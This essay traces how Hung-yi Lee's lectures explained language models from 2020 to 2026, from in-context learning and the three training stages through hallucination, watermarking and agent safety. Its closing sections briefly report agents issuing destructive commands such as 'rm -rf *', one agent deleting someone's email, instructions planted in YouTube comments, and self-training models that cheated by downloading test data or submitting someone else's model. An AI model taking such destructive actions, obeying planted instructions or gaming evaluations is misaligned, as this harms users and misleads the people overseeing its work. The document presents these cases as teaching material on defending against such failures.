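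Random labels are a milder test than Lee's swapped ones, because in a task with two possible answers about half of them are still right. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran the stricter test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They swapped a growing share of the labels and scored the answers against the true ones, so a model that followed the examples would score lower as the share grew. Small models' scores hardly changed. One large OpenAI model's score fell from about 90% to 22.5%, far below what guessing would give, so it must have been following the swapped labels much of the time. Lee concluded that the strongest models do partly understand their examples. The two studies are consistent if this ability appears only in large, capable models, though GPT-3 was large and was among the models that random labels barely affected.

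Lee's next case was Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, which a model could hardly have learned from the web. Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model could translate Kalamang with a grammar book in its prompt. Lee then asked his students what would happen if someone removed the book and asked the model to translate again. The model would fail, because having the book in its prompt had not changed its parameters.

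Lee returned to Kalamang in the September 2025 lecture *一堂課搞懂 Context Engineering 的概念* ("Understanding context engineering in one lesson"), citing a study that narrowed the earlier result. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2025) found that nearly all the improvement came from the book's translated sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. Fine-tuning a translation model gave similar results. These findings are good evidence that a prompt can teach a model something new, but they also weaken the comparison with a student who studies the rules. Lee now put quotation marks around the "Learning" in "in-context learning".

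The wording of a prompt also came to matter less as models improved. Lee's group had once used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to search for prompts that would make GPT-3 give long answers. Repeating the word "ways" worked better than asking for a long answer. GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, depended much less on such tricks. On math word problems, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the June 2023 version's score from 72% to 88%, but the February 2024 version's only from 85% to 89%. Lee commented that a model ought to try its hardest all the time, without being told to think.

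### What pre-training leaves undone

GPT-3 was a finished product after pre-training. From 2023 Lee taught pre-training as the first stage of a longer process, and *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術* explains why with a slide on the drawbacks of learning only from the web. A model that has only learned to continue text won't necessarily answer a question. In his autumn 2025 slides, Lee used the example of asking which mountain is Taiwan's highest. The text could naturally continue with "Yushan", with "Who can tell me?", as on a forum, or with a list of options starting with "(A) Xueshan", as in an exam.

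In his spring 2025 National Taiwan University lecture, *「預訓練–對齊」(Pretrain-Alignment) 範式的強大與極限* ("The power and limits of the pretrain-alignment paradigm"), Lee wrote on a slide that a pre-trained model is simply unusable. When asked "What is Machine Learning?", a small version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with only pre-training gave a reasonable definition and then repeated it. GPT-3 was the same kind of model in 2020, but its users could supply examples. "Unusable" is therefore a fair description for someone who types only a question but too strong for someone who writes a careful few-shot prompt.

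Instruction tuning is the second stage. People write questions with suitable answers, and Lee gave three examples in 2024. The highest mountain in Taiwan is Yushan. "Who are you?" gets the answer "I am an AI". A request to be taught how to hack into a neighbour's Wi-Fi gets "I can't teach you that". Training then plays the word-chain game on the answers. For a question q and an answer a₁, a₂, …, it makes this sum as small as possible:

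L = − Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

This is the pre-training formula with the question held fixed, so the model produces a refusal the same way it produces the name of a mountain. Its parameters make "I can't" a probable start to the reply, without a separate rule about Wi-Fi.

Human-written answers are expensive, so there are few to train on. Lee used the mountain example to show what would go wrong without pre-training. The Chinese question contains the character 最 ("most"). A model could fit the example perfectly with the rule "if the question contains 最, answer Yushan", but it would then give Yushan as the world's deepest ocean trench. A pre-trained model starts with parameters that already continue "the world's highest mountain is" with "Everest". Fine-tuning changes those parameters only a little, so the model is more likely to learn a sensible rule, and it may answer the question about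 Everest without having seen it during fine-tuning.

The second stage can therefore be small. Lee cited Google's figure that instruction tuning for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM took 0.2% as much computation as its pre-training. He also cited LIMA, a version of LLaMA tuned on 1,000 examples. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Lee called instruction tuning 畫龍點睛, "painting in the eyes of a dragon", a Chinese idiom for the last touch that brings a picture to life. The choice of examples still matters, and Lee noted, citing the InstructGPT paper, that the tasks in FLAN differ from what real users ask for.

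The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Lee's April 2024 slides for National Taiwan University, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, the model produces two continuations of the mountain question, "Yushan" and "Who can tell me?". A person marks the first as better, and training makes it more probable and the other less probable. This is easier for people than instruction tuning, because judging an answer takes less work than writing one. In the autumn 2025 slides, the example is a request for help making a gun, and training makes the reply "OK" less probable and a refusal more probable. Brown and colleagues had suggested RLHF in 2020 as one of the remedies for GPT-3's weaknesses.

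By autumn 2025 Lee was comparing the three stages to the years before school, the school years, and working life. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced, and all three still train the model to choose the next piece of text. ChatGPT kept the mechanism he had taught in 2020, but the two later stages produce most of the manner that users recognise.

### The gatekeeper

In February 2024 Lee showed his class a slide from his 2019 machine learning course that illustrates regression, classification and generation with a picture from *Hunter × Hunter*. He was therefore using the metaphor at least a year before GPT-3. He added a 2024 update beside the picture, saying that Kurapika, one of the manga's main characters, was still nowhere near reaching the Dark Continent, but that humanity could be said to have met the continent's gatekeeper.

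The first half is a joke about the manga, which is known for its long breaks. The second half presumably refers to ChatGPT and similar systems, since they are the subject of the lecture. A gatekeeper stands at the entrance, so the image suggests that people have come a long way but most of the territory is still ahead.

In the same lecture, Lee taught that a long enough series of classifications is a way of generating, although he had put classification and generation on different continents of his 2019 map. He calculated that if Chinese had 1,000 common characters, there would be 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible texts of 100 characters, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. No program could list all those texts and pick the best. A language model instead chooses one character at a time, so it makes 100 choices from a list of 1,000, and each choice is a classification problem.

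He also pointed out that machines were generating text long before ChatGPT, citing Google Translate as an example and linking to his own 2015 course. The new development was one model for every task, which had been the "ambition" in the GPT-3 lecture.

Large models had become much less impressive by 2024. Lee's course that year was for beginners and required no mathematics or programming, yet he told students that their homework would include training a model with 7 billion parameters. That is more than four times the size of GPT-2, which had made headlines in 2019, though only a twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3. Meta had made this possible by releasing its LLaMA models for others to adapt. Students could also use adapters, which add a small number of new parameters to train and leave the original ones unchanged.

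Lee illustrated the change with another monster. In the anime *Frieren*, heroes seal away a demon whose killing spell nobody can stop. When the demon escapes 80 years later, mages have studied the spell so thoroughly that a young apprentice can block it. On Lee's slide, GPT-2 is the demon and the students are the mages. In 2020 he had presented GPT-3's size as something to marvel at, but this comparison is about how quickly an impressive model becomes an exercise for students.

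### The dark little room

In the first lecture of his autumn 2025 course, Lee used the word-chain game to explain why models make things up. He asked ChatGPT, with its search function off, for information that included a web address, and it produced one that did not exist. A plausible address continues the text well even if it doesn't exist. Lee compared the model to someone in a little room without daylight who sees only the text people pass in. If they ask for today's date and the text doesn't include it, the model can only make one up. He concluded that people are responsible for putting enough information into the prompt.

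In 2020, the GPT-3 lecture covered closed-book question answering, in which the model answers without looking anything up. By 2025, Lee was teaching students to let the model look things up. He called the wider skill context engineering, which means putting what the model needs into its input and keeping out what it doesn't. The better models of 2025 could take in over a million tokens, about 500 times as many as GPT-3, but Lee warned that they would not necessarily understand everything they could read. Models may overlook material in the middle of a long input, and adding more search results can eventually make answers worse.

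### From harmful words to harmful actions

By May 2024, Lee had devoted a whole lecture to safety. Two months earlier, Lee had introduced the reason by telling students that nobody used to worry about a machine saying the wrong thing, because a classifier can only pick from a list. A generative model can say anything, including insults and plagiarised text, so the freedom that had put generation on the Dark Continent also made it dangerous.

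The May lecture covered false statements, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Lee described measuring bias by giving a model the complaint "My boyfriend ignores me", then the same sentence with "girlfriend", and comparing how positive or negative the two replies are. Researchers can also train a second model to search for inputs that make this difference as large as possible. Unlike OpenAI's word comparisons for GPT-3, this method tests how a model responds to the people who use it.

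People had struggled to identify GPT-3's news articles in OpenAI's experiment. Lee told his students that training a classifier to detect machine-written text is not easy either, and explained watermarking as an alternative. In his simplified version, the developer divides all tokens into a green and a red group. The model slightly favours green tokens in odd positions and red ones in even positions. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a program can count the matches. If the groups are equally common, ordinary text of 200 tokens should match about 100 times, give or take 7, so 140 matches would be very strong evidence of a watermark. Lee added that other researchers were working on ways to remove watermarks.

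In 2026 Lee turned to what models do. He opened that spring's course with OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to the user's computer, and remarked that AI used to talk but not act. The model still plays the word-chain game, but some of the text it writes now consists of commands, which OpenClaw carries out. A command such as `rm -rf *` can delete the user's files. Lee commented that there is only a thin line between an AI doing things and an AI causing trouble when he discussed an agent that had deleted someone's email.

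He described two kinds of defence. The user can write an instruction into the agent's memory, for example to read comments on YouTube without obeying them, but this works only if the model follows it. Alternatively, OpenClaw can check each command before running it. That check is ordinary code, and Lee argued that it makes no exceptions because it has no intelligence. He advised students to treat an agent like an intern by giving it a separate computer, withholding their usual passwords, and having someone check its work. The first assignment listed in National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* (2026) was on defending a model against malicious instructions.

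In two lectures that May, Lee asked whether AI can improve itself. He quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who forecast an over 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark compared this to crossing the Rubicon, and Lee replied that in May 2026 humanity was probably still on the riverbank. In the work Lee reviewed, models that tried to train themselves still needed outside information. They could train weaker models, but they sometimes cheated, for instance by downloading the test data and training on it or by submitting a model that someone else had already trained.

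Lee ended the second lecture by asking whether this growth could get out of control. He explained misalignment, a mismatch between the goal people intend and the one a system pursues, using the example of an animal's tail. If a long tail is a sign of health, choosing long-tailed mates helps the young survive, but the tail is only a stand-in for survival, and animals can come to prefer it for its own sake. Six years after joking about Skynet, Lee took his last example of how a machine might go wrong from *I, Robot*, a film in which a computer tries to take control of humanity for humanity's own good.
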